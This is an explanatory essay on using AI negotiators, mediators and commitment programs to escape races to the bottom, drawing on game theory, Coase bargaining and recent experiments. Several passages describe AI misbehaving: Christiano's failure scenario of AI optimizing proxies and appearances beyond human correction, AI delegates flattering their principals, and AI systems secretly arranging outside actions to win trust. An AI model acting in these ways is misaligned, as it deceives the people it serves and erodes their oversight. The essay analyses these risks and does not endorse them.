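# AI-assisted coordination as a way out of races to the bottom

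## Races to the bottom, proxy measures and the proposed role of AI

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party gives up something that all of them value, because any party that keeps it falls behind the others. The phrase usually describes governments that undercut one another's taxes and regulations to attract business, but the same pattern occurs in arms races, advertising and the rush to build more powerful AI. Some writers now propose AI as a remedy, expecting it to make agreements between competitors easier to reach and keep.

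A game between two firms shows how such a race works. Each firm decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful (for example, by testing its product properly) or to cut corners. The table gives their earnings, Firm A's first.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful too and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners. A therefore earns 1 more by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut corners and earn 1 each, when both could have earned 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and its outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own choice alone. The managers can study the table together, agree that 3 is better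 than 1, and still cut corners.

A fine of more than 1 for cutting corners would make care the better choice whatever the rival does. If an inspector catches only some of the cheating, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed 1 to deter a firm that maximizes its average earnings, so a one-in-four chance calls for a fine above 4. But someone has to write the rule, detect violations and collect the fine, and two firms on their own have no one to do this.

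### Moloch

The blogger Scott Alexander generalized the pattern in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He took the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for the forces that push competitors into outcomes they all dislike. *Moloch*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the idea as a bad Nash equilibrium that no individual can escape by acting alone. Alexander's examples include arms races, farming, schooling and corporate welfare. In each, people compete for one thing and get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest follow or drop out. Eventually everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have lost what they sacrificed.

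Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not yet destroyed everything people value. Spare resources allow for some inefficiency. Physical limits mean that some sacrifices bring no competitive advantage. Firms have to please customers, and politicians have to please voters. People also coordinate through laws, professional codes and social disapproval. He expected technology to weaken the first three restraints and leave coordination as the main one, and he doubted it would be enough. He hoped for a single superintelligent AI with human values that would end the competition by winning it. The proposals for AI-assisted coordination are less drastic, since they leave the competitors in place and try to widen what they can agree on.

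Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply, objects that Alexander is too pessimistic and that outcomes improve if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100. The two-firm game allows a rough check. If each firm adds its rival's earnings, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own, then against a careful rival, care is worth 3 + 3*w* and cutting corners is worth 4. Against a rival that cuts corners, care is worth 4*w* and cutting corners is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases care is the better choice only when *w* is above 1/3, so a weight of 5 percent changes nothing. If the temptation is smaller, so that a lone corner-cutter earns 3.1 and its careful rival 0.9, 5 percent is just enough. A little goodwill can therefore overcome small temptations, which probably explains a good deal of everyday decency, but it is a weak defence where the winner takes a market or a military lead.

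### Proxies and Goodhart's law

So far the numbers in the table have stood for what the firms really want. In practice, firms, police forces and governments mostly pursue proxies, which are measurable quantities, such as profit or clicks, that stand in for what people care about. A measure that tracked something well tends to stop tracking it once rewards depend on the measure. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

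A made-up case shows why. A firm has ten hours a week, and its income depends on customer ratings. An hour spent on quality adds 1 to the product's real worth and 1 to its rating. As long as the firm knows no other way to raise the rating, the two rise and fall together, and the rating looks like an excellent measure of worth. Then someone discovers that an hour spent coaxing reviews out of customers adds 2 to the rating and nothing to the worth. The firm moves all ten hours to reviews, and the rating climbs from 10 to 20 while the worth falls from 10 to 0. The rating was a flawed measure from the start, but the flaw did no harm until someone searched hard enough to find it.

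Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the observation that machine learning searches hard for strategies that work. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work. No quick experiment can settle the second question, so whoever helps Bob has to understand the issue. Christiano gives similar pairs: lower reported crime versus less actual crime, higher reported life satisfaction versus a good life, and wealth on paper versus real control over resources. In each pair, the easily measured goal is already easier to pursue. He argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can try enormous numbers of strategies wherever feedback is quick and clear.

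He then describes what happens as proxies are optimized more strongly. Companies at first profit by giving consumers things they want, but eventually profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Advisers persuade investors who try to do good with their returns that they have done so. For a while, people notice these problems and respond with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. But as the system grows more complex, devising these fixes becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People hand the task to the same trial and error, which again depends on something easy to measure. AI increasingly runs the resulting economy, which pushes proxies up while the value they stood for stagnates or falls.

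Christiano writes that some states may put on the brakes, but that they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. They are in the same position as the careful firm that earns 0. He also doesn't expect a clear moment of alarm, because people really will be getting richer for a time, and the system optimizes for looking prosperous, among other things.

Christiano offers this scenario without data or a formal model, and he says that none of its concerns are new. Much of it is familiar from lobbying and from bureaucracies that manage their own statistics. He adds the claim that AI will improve the pursuit of measurable goals faster than it improves people's grasp of goals that are hard to measure. This could turn out to be false if AI also makes those goals easier to measure. He also says the scenario is what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the property of an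 AI system that tries to do what its principal (the person or organization it acts for) wants. People disagree about whether solving it would be enough, and doubters often cite Andrew Critch's story of a "production web" of automated companies.

### Coordination failure and measurement failure

Alexander and Christiano describe different problems, although the symptoms can look alike. In a coordination failure, the parties know of an outcome they would all prefer but cannot reach or keep an agreement on it. The payoffs in the game's table are accurate, but the firms are stuck in a cell that is worse for all of them than another. In a measurement failure, the measures people use to judge and reward outcomes do not track what they value, so the cell with the highest total payoff may be a bad outcome.

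The *Moloch* entry describes an everyday coordination failure among scientists who compete for grants. Each spends more time on applications to keep up with colleagues who are doing the same. The pool of money stays the same size, so together they lose research time and gain nothing. They know this, but if they all promised to cap their hours, each would have a reason to break the promise.

A police chief whose budget depends on lowering the number of reported crimes can do so by making crimes tedious to report. This is a measurement failure, because the city is rewarding a drop in reports rather than a drop in crime. No rival police force pushes the chief into this, so there is no one to make an agreement with.

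Alexander's essay describes a case with both a race to the bottom and a failed proxy measure. Coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes their customers ill. Growers who refuse to spray produce less and lose out to those who spray, so even growers with a conscience are under pressure to use it. Because customers don't know about the pesticide, sales are no longer a fair guide to whether the coffee is good for them. The growers might manage to agree not to use this pesticide, but sales would be no better a guide to the harm done by the next one.

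Fixing a coordination failure does not necessarily fix a measurement failure. The stronger claim that parties cannot coordinate well unless they already have good measures is more contentious.

### Four obstacles to agreement, and a job for AI at each

The research organization Forethought has described the proposed tools in the most detail, in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) and *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues for bargaining through AI agents in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Obadia (2026) sets out a similar programme at the UK research agency ARIA. Researchers in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can help people and one another cooperate, work on many of the underlying problems.

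Their proposals address four obstacles that can keep competitors from reaching the better outcome. One is high transaction costs, the economists' term for the costs of finding the parties to a deal, negotiating it and enforcing it. Two firms need only one conversation, but fifty firms form 1,225 pairs, and each firm has information it would rather keep from the others. Forethought observes that negotiations often miss the best available deal, especially when time is short, there are many parties or they cannot share information openly. It suggests giving each party an AI delegate that learns what the party wants and negotiates on that basis. A neutral AI mediator would hear each side's position in confidence and search for a bargain that all of them would accept.

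The two firms could agree to be careful, but the agreement alone would not bind them, because the payoffs in the table would be unchanged and each firm would still get 1 more by cutting corners. They lack a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it impossible to break a promise later or penalizes doing so. Forethought imagines AI adjudicators that settle disputes quickly and cheaply and release or withhold money that the parties have set aside in advance. Sufficiently robust systems might even enforce parts of a treaty. Forethought acknowledges that the power to bind oneself also makes threats credible and could set off a race to extort.

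Another problem is undetected cheating. Firms that meet every month can deter cheating themselves, since each can threaten to cut corners for good after the other's first betrayal. With the numbers in the table, that threat keeps both careful as long as each firm values next month's earnings at least a third as much as this month's. But it works only if each firm can detect the other's betrayal. The evidence of good behaviour is often secret, because a firm will not open its designs to a competitor and a state will not open its weapons sites to an enemy. The proposed solution is an AI inspector that looks at everything and reports only whether the other side is keeping the agreement. Human inspectors remember what they see, and somebody can bribe or question them. The hope is to build an AI inspector that cannot disclose what it sees.

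The game also leaves out a difficulty, because it gives the firms a ready-made option called "careful". In practice, someone has to define "careful" in rules that still work when the product changes and do not reward something worse. Sometimes nobody knows how to design such rules, even when everyone would welcome them. Forethought uses "charter tech" to mean AI that would help people foresee how a governance decision will affect later cooperation, and design institutions accordingly.

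Removing three of these obstacles may achieve nothing if the fourth stays. An easily negotiated, well-drafted treaty with heavy penalties does little if nobody can tell who is breaking it. Forethought thinks people can already experiment with low-stakes automated negotiation, but says the security needed for high-stakes use does not exist today. It also says nobody has solved the problem of getting an AI delegate to serve its principal's real interests when flattering the principal would be easier.

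## Bargaining through AI agents

Most proposals for AI bargaining rest on an argument that the economist Ronald Coase made in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). Suppose a factory saves $20,000 by polluting, and the smoke costs each of 10,000 residents $3, or $30,000 in all. If the law allows the factory to pollute, the residents could each pay it $2.50, or $25,000 in all, to stop. Each resident would then gain 50 cents, and the factory would gain $5,000.

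If the law instead gives the residents a right to clean air, the factory has to buy their permission to pollute. They would want at least $30,000, which is more than the factory saves by polluting, so it stops. The air ends up clean in both cases, and the law decides only who pays. According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining is free and nothing else gets in its way, people reach the arrangement with the greatest total value, whoever holds the right at the start.

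Bargaining is rarely free, and it can cost more than the deal is worth. Suppose a factory has the right to pollute, and a deal with the 10,000 residents affected would be worth $10,000. If it costs $5 a head to find the residents, agree on a sum and collect it, organizing them costs $50,000, so nobody does it and the factory keeps polluting. If software cut the cost to 5 cents a head, organizing them would cost $500 and leave $9,500 to share.

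Even then, each resident gains by letting the others pay. If one person refuses, the other 9,999 still raise $24,997.50, enough to satisfy the factory. The refuser gets $3 worth of clean air for nothing, while each neighbour who paid is 50 cents better off. Everyone can reason this way, and once more than 2,000 residents refuse, the collection falls below $20,000 and the smoke returns. Economists call this free-riding, and an AI delegate that served only its own principal would recommend it.

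A contract that took effect only if all 10,000 residents signed would remove this temptation, since a single refusal would bring back the smoke. But it would also give every resident a veto. Anyone could claim that smoke hardly bothers him and agree to sign only if he paid nothing, and the others couldn't tell whether he was bluffing.

### Krier's proposal

Krier thinks AI delegates could make Coase's bargains practical across much of daily life. Through long conversations, a delegate might learn that the person it represents tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car to work if this added less than ten minutes. It could then use these details when negotiating with millions of other delegates.

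Krier's main example is access to a street. A family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks. A delivery company's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour, then either pays the residents or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero, whereas a ban on traffic would treat her journey like any other. Krier suggests making small payments enforceable through reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part.

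He wants some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, to be settled by vote rather than by price, with delegates' votes counting equally however rich their principals are. But his own example of such a question uses prices. A developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to find a sum that every homeowner would accept, which encourages an owner to hold out for a fortune.

Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest sum she would accept, and the software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Every owner receives the same price. Krier argues that owners then do best by being honest, because an inflated figure might kill the deal and would not increase the owner's own payment. For owners who still name absurd sums, he proposes a tax on the price they declare, so someone who claims $10 million to block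 a development would pay tax on $10 million. A group that vetoed a project would also have to compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as tenants facing higher rents.

Krier concedes that bargaining has several limits. It cannot settle whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, so he leaves that to existing law and democratic politics. Wealth also affects the result, since a poor farmer who needs cash may sell pollution rights cheaply. Krier suggests public vouchers for AI services, which would give the farmer a better negotiator but leave him just as short of money. The state still has to make a trucking company pay if it breaks its agreement, and Krier admits that rulers cannot easily bind themselves. Somebody who wants to release a deadly pathogen has no interest in a deal, so Krier wants the state to prohibit actions with catastrophic risks. That puts some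 of the most serious dangers of an AI race outside his bargaining system.

He expects the cost of good representation to fall, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. In the comments the Cosmos Institute published under his essay, one reader doubts that this will hold for AI agents, because they may differ in ability far more than people do. The comparison with phones looks weak if an agent negotiates better with more computing power, because the rich could then buy better deals.

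ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) draws on Krier's essay for a research programme on secure dealings between agents. ARIA is funding the work with nearly £50 million and building a test site, which it expects to open in early 2027, where AI agents will run small organizations that trade and sell real products. Obadia, who wrote the programme's thesis, says agents have to follow their users' preferences, be capable enough for the task, and deal safely with others whose aims conflict with theirs. He leaves the first two requirements to the AI industry and believes work on the third can progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

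That is plausible for the security of a transaction. In one of the thesis's examples, a borrower shares her financial history with a lender and receives proof that the lender has deleted it. The proof is valid whether or not her agent chose a sensible loan. But cryptography can only establish what happened to the information people supply. If a homeowner would accept $30,000 but tells his delegate he won't take less than $50,000, no proof about the delegate's conduct will reveal his true minimum.

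### Why some good deals still fail

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information of this kind destroys some good deals even when talking costs nothing. Their theorem concerns a seller who knows the lowest price she would accept and a buyer who knows the highest price he would pay. Neither knows the other's figure. The two figures come from independent, continuous distributions with overlapping ranges, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

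- The trade happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Each side does best by reporting its true figure if the other does the same.
- No outsider puts in money.

Despite its honesty condition, the theorem also covers procedures in which people bluff, because for any such procedure one can construct another in which they report honestly and get the same results. It therefore applies to haggling, auctions and AI mediators.

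In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If *d* is the buyer's value minus the seller's, positive values of *d* have density 1 − *d*, so the average gain from making every worthwhile trade is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best procedure meeting the other three conditions makes a trade only when *d* is at least 1/4. The same integral from 1/4 to 1 is 9/64, or about 84 percent of the possible gain. Nearly 44 percent of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones that would produce the smallest gains.

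A familiar procedure achieves this result. The buyer and seller submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If these values are in millions of dollars, a buyer who values a patent at $600,000 offers about $483,000, while a seller who would accept $400,000 asks for about $517,000. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of $500,000. Delegates would face the same incentives even if they could exchange unlimited messages for free. An outsider could pay both sides enough to make them reveal their true values, but the smallest sufficient subsidy in this example averages 1/6 per pair, or about $167,000, which equals the entire average gain from trade.

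A loss of 16 percent may be tolerable, but when many parties share one outcome, the loss can be almost total, as George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990. Suppose each resident's loss from the pollution in the factory example is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6, and only the resident knows it. The average is still $3, and the factory still needs $2 a head to stop. With 10,000 residents, everyone can be practically certain that stopping the pollution is worthwhile. Yet under any voluntary scheme without a subsidy, the chance of a deal falls towards zero as the number of residents grows, if the cost per head stays the same.

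The reason is that a resident who loses $5 will admit it, and pay accordingly, only if the admission has a reasonable chance of deciding whether the factory stops. Among 10,000 residents that chance is almost zero, so he does better by claiming that the smoke hardly bothers him. The organizer can then collect little more from each resident than the lowest loss anyone might plausibly have, which here is zero. If it were common knowledge that everybody lost at least $2, the organizer could charge everybody $2. A compulsory tax of $2 would also work, but it would leave a third of the residents worse off, and it is the kind of coercion Krier hopes to avoid.

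Many parties can bargain without much exaggeration in an ordinary market, because a seller who asks too much loses the sale to a competitor. Exaggeration becomes a problem when all the parties share a single outcome. An agreement to end a race to the bottom is often like this, because a firm that stays out can take customers from those that join. Every firm's consent is therefore valuable, and each has a reason to overstate how much it would lose by joining.

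### Is honesty the best play in a bargaining club?

Krier's clubs have the same problem. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 to consent to a building, and the developer would pay up to $120,000 in total. If all three must agree and each receives the same price, that price must be at least the third owner's minimum of $30,000. At $30,000 each, the developer pays $90,000 and the third owner gains nothing.

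If she had entered $38,000, the common price would have risen to $38,000 and the total to $114,000. The developer would still have accepted, and she would have been $8,000 better off. She doesn't know that hers is the highest figure, but if someone else's is higher, a small exaggeration makes no difference. If hers is the highest, an honest figure leaves her no profit, and a small exaggeration probably gives her some. So on average she gains by exaggerating a little. Krier is right that the risk of losing the deal discourages absurd demands, but he is wrong that an inflated figure cannot increase the owner's payment.

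His claim holds if the developer can do without one of the owners. Suppose he wants to buy two of three similar plots. The club could sell him the two cheapest and pay each seller $30,000, the price the third owner asked. Neither seller could then get more by asking for more. But an ugly building spoils the view for all three owners, so the developer can't do without any of them.

Another way to get honest answers is to fix the price in advance. At $25,000 each, no owner can gain by lying, but the third owner refuses and blocks a project worth $120,000 to the developer that would cost the owners only $60,000. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, a fixed price of 1/2 yields an expected gain from trade of 1/8, which is 75 percent of the possible 1/6. SIGecom, an association for research on economics and computation, has published a survey of work that avoids their impossibility result by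 having a platform learn from many trades. The benchmark in this work is usually the best fixed price, so even a platform that matched it would miss some good trades.

The tax on declared prices also needs a carefully chosen rate. Suppose the rate is 5 percent a year and a developer may buy an owner's consent at the price she declared. Adding $1,000 to an honest price costs her $50 a year in tax and brings in $1,000 if a sale goes through. If the chance of a sale is 5 percent a year, the expected gain equals the tax, and she does best by being honest. If the chance is 10 percent, she gains by declaring too much, and if it is 1 percent, she gains by declaring too little. Because the chance of a sale varies between owners, no single rate suits them all. The tax also makes people pay each year to keep a right they already have, so the arrangement is no longer entirely voluntary.

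The researchers at Forethought accept that players will sometimes benefit from misleading a neutral AI mediator, and they look for designs in which the benefit is rare or small. They point out that the theorems assume rational players, while real players may be unable to work out the best lie, especially if it is sensitive to the details of the procedure. They also have some hope that reputation, repeated dealing, and negotiations with more parties and more issues will help, though they say they have no theorem to support this.

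The argument from limited rationality gets weaker as the technology improves, since a capable delegate would be good at working out a profitable bluff. The argument from repeated dealing has stronger support. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many similar decisions can make the losses from private information nearly disappear. For example, two companies with a hundred deals to settle might each be allowed to call only twenty very important. A company that exaggerates the importance of one deal then has fewer such claims left for the others. This might work well for delivery trucks that use the same streets every day, but it is less help with a treaty that a government negotiates once in a generation.

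### Experiments with AI negotiators

The theorems describe the best that perfectly rational negotiators could do. Today's AI agents also miss bargains that nobody has any reason to conceal. Imas, an economist, and Krishnan, a blogger, tested this with a simple barter game. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. Small groups did well, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50 percent. This is an old problem with barter. A farmer who has apples and wants a chicken may find that the chicken's owner doesn't want apples. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, and there may be no pair in which each has what the other wants.

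A central planner improved the results slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs did not help much either, and they never used the IOUs as money, even though language models can explain why money is useful. When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange with money, bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100 percent. With eight agents, the exchange handled only 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages. It ran without cash shortages or other friction, so this is a best case. The result supports Krier's emphasis on prices but counts against his hope that order will emerge largely from the bottom up, since the agents succeeded only after Imas and Krishnan had built them a market.

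Many real negotiations are harder than barter because each partial deal limits the next. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) built games in which pairs of players make a series of binding commitments. Some of the games came from a climate negotiation exercise. Every player knew what all the others wanted, yet none of the planning and learning methods they tested was best across all the games. The methods were specialized algorithms rather than AI delegates, but the results show that finding a good sequence of deals can be difficult even when everyone's preferences are known.

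In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied people who could choose whether to use AI. They put 243 participants into groups of three to trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each of the 81 groups played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate made the move itself, which the player could not veto. All three used the same language model.

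In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI had captured 54 percent of the greatest possible gain. Groups with access to the delegate captured about 8 percentage points more, while the advisor and the coach made little difference. The researchers call the delegate's improvement significant in the paper's abstract, but the evidence is weaker once they correct for testing three kinds of help, which raises the p-value from 0.033 to 0.10.

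Nevertheless, 44 percent of participants said they would choose the advisor for another game, and only 19 percent chose the delegate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people who kept control reduced the gains by changing or ignoring some of the AI's better offers. In the advisor games, accepted offers made with AI help created an average joint gain of 3.2, compared with 2.7 for offers that players wrote themselves. The time limit may partly explain why players changed or ignored the AI's offers. They had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took more than ten of them to respond, which left little time to consider its advice.

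The experimenters also told the players exactly what each chip was worth to them. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament between negotiating programs for freight carriers and shippers, similarly gives each language model its exact limits. Neither design tests whether a delegate can find out what its principal wants, as it must in Krier's asthma example.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes the largest of these experiments, an international competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for AI negotiators. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Warmth, dominance and planning mattered in these negotiations, as they do in human bargaining. If instructions make this much difference, people who are good at writing them will probably get better deals, even when everyone uses the same model.

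People may also treat an AI agent worse than they would treat the person it represents. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three over ten rounds. Any two players could close a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned an average of 73 pence per round, compared with 88 pence for those labelled as human, a difference of about 18 percent.

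Most of the gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion. Players labelled human who faced one opponent with each label opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Telling players that the AI was acting for a person barely changed the gap in earnings, although the experiment could not rule out a modest effect. Groups in which everyone was labelled AI earned nearly as much as groups in which everyone was labelled human, 77 pence against 81. The penalty might therefore fall mainly on early adopters and shrink once most people use AI delegates. No AI took part in the bargaining, so the experiment cannot show whether a skilful delegate would make up the loss.

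### What cheap bargaining does to markets

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues ask what happens when many people use such agents at once, and they expect real gains. An agent can compare thousands of offers, and it is less likely than a person to fall for a contract designed to exploit careless customers. Agents could also make better matching systems practical. Economists have long known how to match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. But the method requires everyone to rank many options, and few people have the patience. An agent could write the ranking from a description of what its user wants.

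Yet the effort that agents remove sometimes serves a purpose. When a job application takes an evening to write, sending one shows that the applicant is interested. Suppose 100 applicants each apply to 5 of 50 jobs, so that each employer receives 10 applications on average. If agents make applying effortless and everyone applies everywhere, each employer receives 100 applications and can't tell from them who wants the job. An applicant who still sends only five is at a disadvantage, so easier transactions have created a small race to the bottom.

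Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by restoring some friction, for example by charging for each post. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for access. Sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare. Bargaining could also take longer. In standard economic models, people settle because their time is valuable, but an agent can keep many negotiations open for months. That could help a patient buyer, but it would also make holding out easier for the owner who wants a fortune for her consent.

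Whose interests an agent serves also depends partly on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent provided by a shopping platform to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. It is convenient and works well on that platform, but it may steer people towards whatever benefits the platform. An agent that people bring themselves should serve them better, though the platform can restrict its access. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents. The economics blog Knowledge Problem argues that when agents make some parts of a transaction easier, other parts become the constraint, including specifying what one wants and monitoring the agent. Customers who cannot tell whether their agent got them a good deal will struggle to know when to switch.

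## Making promises binding with AI

If Krier's delivery company refuses to pay the residents it made a deal with, a court can force it to, but no court can force two rival governments to keep an agreement. When one could gain by breaking the agreement later, the other may refuse to sign, even though both would be better off with it.

### Why states fight when a bargain is available

Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in the case of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that wars are costly, so some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two countries dispute a territory that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently reduce this income by a fifth. Country A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the winner gets the remaining 80 a year. The expected yearly income from a war is therefore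 48 for A and 32 for B, so both would do better with any division of the territory's income that gives A between 48 and 68.

Governments may fail to agree on such a division because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese knew more about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

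Governments may fail to make peace even when they know everything about each other. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. The victim of a betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate, whereas firms that meet every month can punish a betrayal the following month.

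A large advantage to striking first puts countries in the same position. If attacking first adds 15 percentage points to a country's chance of winning, country A can expect 60 a year from a surprise attack and country B can expect 44. To prefer peace, they would need 104 between them, but the territory yields only 100. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often so large. He thinks it more often raises the risk of war by leaving fewer divisions of the territory that both sides would keep to.

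Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that several kinds of war have the same underlying cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 a year, war would destroy a fifth of that, and B's chance of winning will rise from 40 to 80 percent next year. From then on, B could get 64 a year by fighting, so it would leave A at most 36. Even if B hands over the entire 100 this year, a patient A does better by fighting now for 48 a year. B would promise A 50 a year forever to prevent this, but both know that B would break the promise once it was strong.

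In Powell's model, sufficiently patient countries fight when the shift in what the rising country can get by force exceeds what the war would destroy. Here the shift is 32 a year and the war destroys 20. If B's chance of winning rose only to 60 percent, the shift would be 16 and A could still hope for 52 a year, so peace would be possible.

Better information doesn't solve this problem and can even make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become increasingly confident that Hitler was someone it was unwilling to satisfy, not because it was unsure what would satisfy him.

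The economist Daron Acemoglu made a related argument about politics within countries in "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" (2003). A dictator may hold back his country's economy because growth would strengthen his opponents. In principle, the citizens could pay him to step down and still come out ahead. But no outside authority can enforce the deal. Once he gives up power, he cannot make them keep paying, and if he stays and promises reform, they cannot make him keep his word. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study of this argument, found that groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if one player had more than another.

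### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have shown that two parties can, in theory, bind themselves to each other without an enforcer of this kind. Each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for it, and each program can read the other's text. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) formalized this idea, which *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits to a 1988 article by Howard. In the two-firm game, both firms might submit a program that is careful if the other program is identical to it and cuts corners otherwise.

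When both firms submit this program, the texts match, so both are careful and each earns 3. If one firm submits anything else, the texts differ, its rival cuts corners, and the firm that switched earns at most 1. Neither firm can gain by switching, so being careful is an equilibrium even if the firms play only once. "I'll be careful if you will" is normally circular, because each side is waiting for the other. The programs avoid this because they can compare texts without first working out what the other will do.

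Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the two-firm game that minimum is 1. The programs could therefore require Firm A always to be careful and Firm B to toss a coin to decide whether to be careful, so that A averages 1.5 and B averages 3.5. The firms still have to agree on which programs to submit, and each would prefer an unequal deal that favours it.

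Ordinary businesses make simpler versions of such commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. No shop can then win customers by undercutting the others, so they may all charge what a monopolist would.

Exact matching is fragile. If Firm B's programmer adds a space, or writes the same rule in different words, the texts no longer match and both firms cut corners. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria of this kind "very brittle".

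In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues proposed a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will be careful towards it, and is careful if it finds one. Two such programs don't get stuck waiting for each other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the theorem guarantees that the system can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs are careful. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and be careful, making the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement, and the programs will find that proof if they search long enough. This works even if the two programs' texts differ.

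Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) uses simulation instead of proof. With a small probability, say 1 percent, his program is careful without checking what its opponent would do. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to see how it would act against it, and does the same. The opponent's program may in turn run a copy of the first program, and so on. When both firms use Oesterheld's program, the chain ends after an average of 100 runs, when one copy is careful without checking. All the programs above it then copy that choice. A firm that always cuts corners against this program earns an average of 1.03, while a firm that is always careful earns 3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

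These programs work only if they control what the firms do. Tennenholtz assumes that the players carry out the actions their programs select. If the managers can overrule the program after the rival has read it, the firms are back in the original game.

Today's AI systems also have no short text that would explain their behaviour to a rival. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post on how AI systems might bind themselves, warns that large trained systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains. They might be worse than people at judging one another's honesty, because humans share an evolutionary history and AI systems trained in different ways do not. Some systems might rebuild themselves in a simpler form to win trust, but others would still have to check that they hadn't secretly arranged something in the outside world beforehand.

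### Revealing secrets only to those who won't exploit them

The Japanese in 1904 needed a way to prove their strength without giving away their plans. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to such problems. In its example, one country offers to split a territory with another but doesn't know how strong the other's army is. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a small offer, and a strong opponent goes to war.

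The strong country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Its rival wouldn't attack either place on a guess, because it would lose more from a mistaken attack than it would gain from a successful one. If it knew the right place, it would attack. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war that proof of its strength could have prevented happens.

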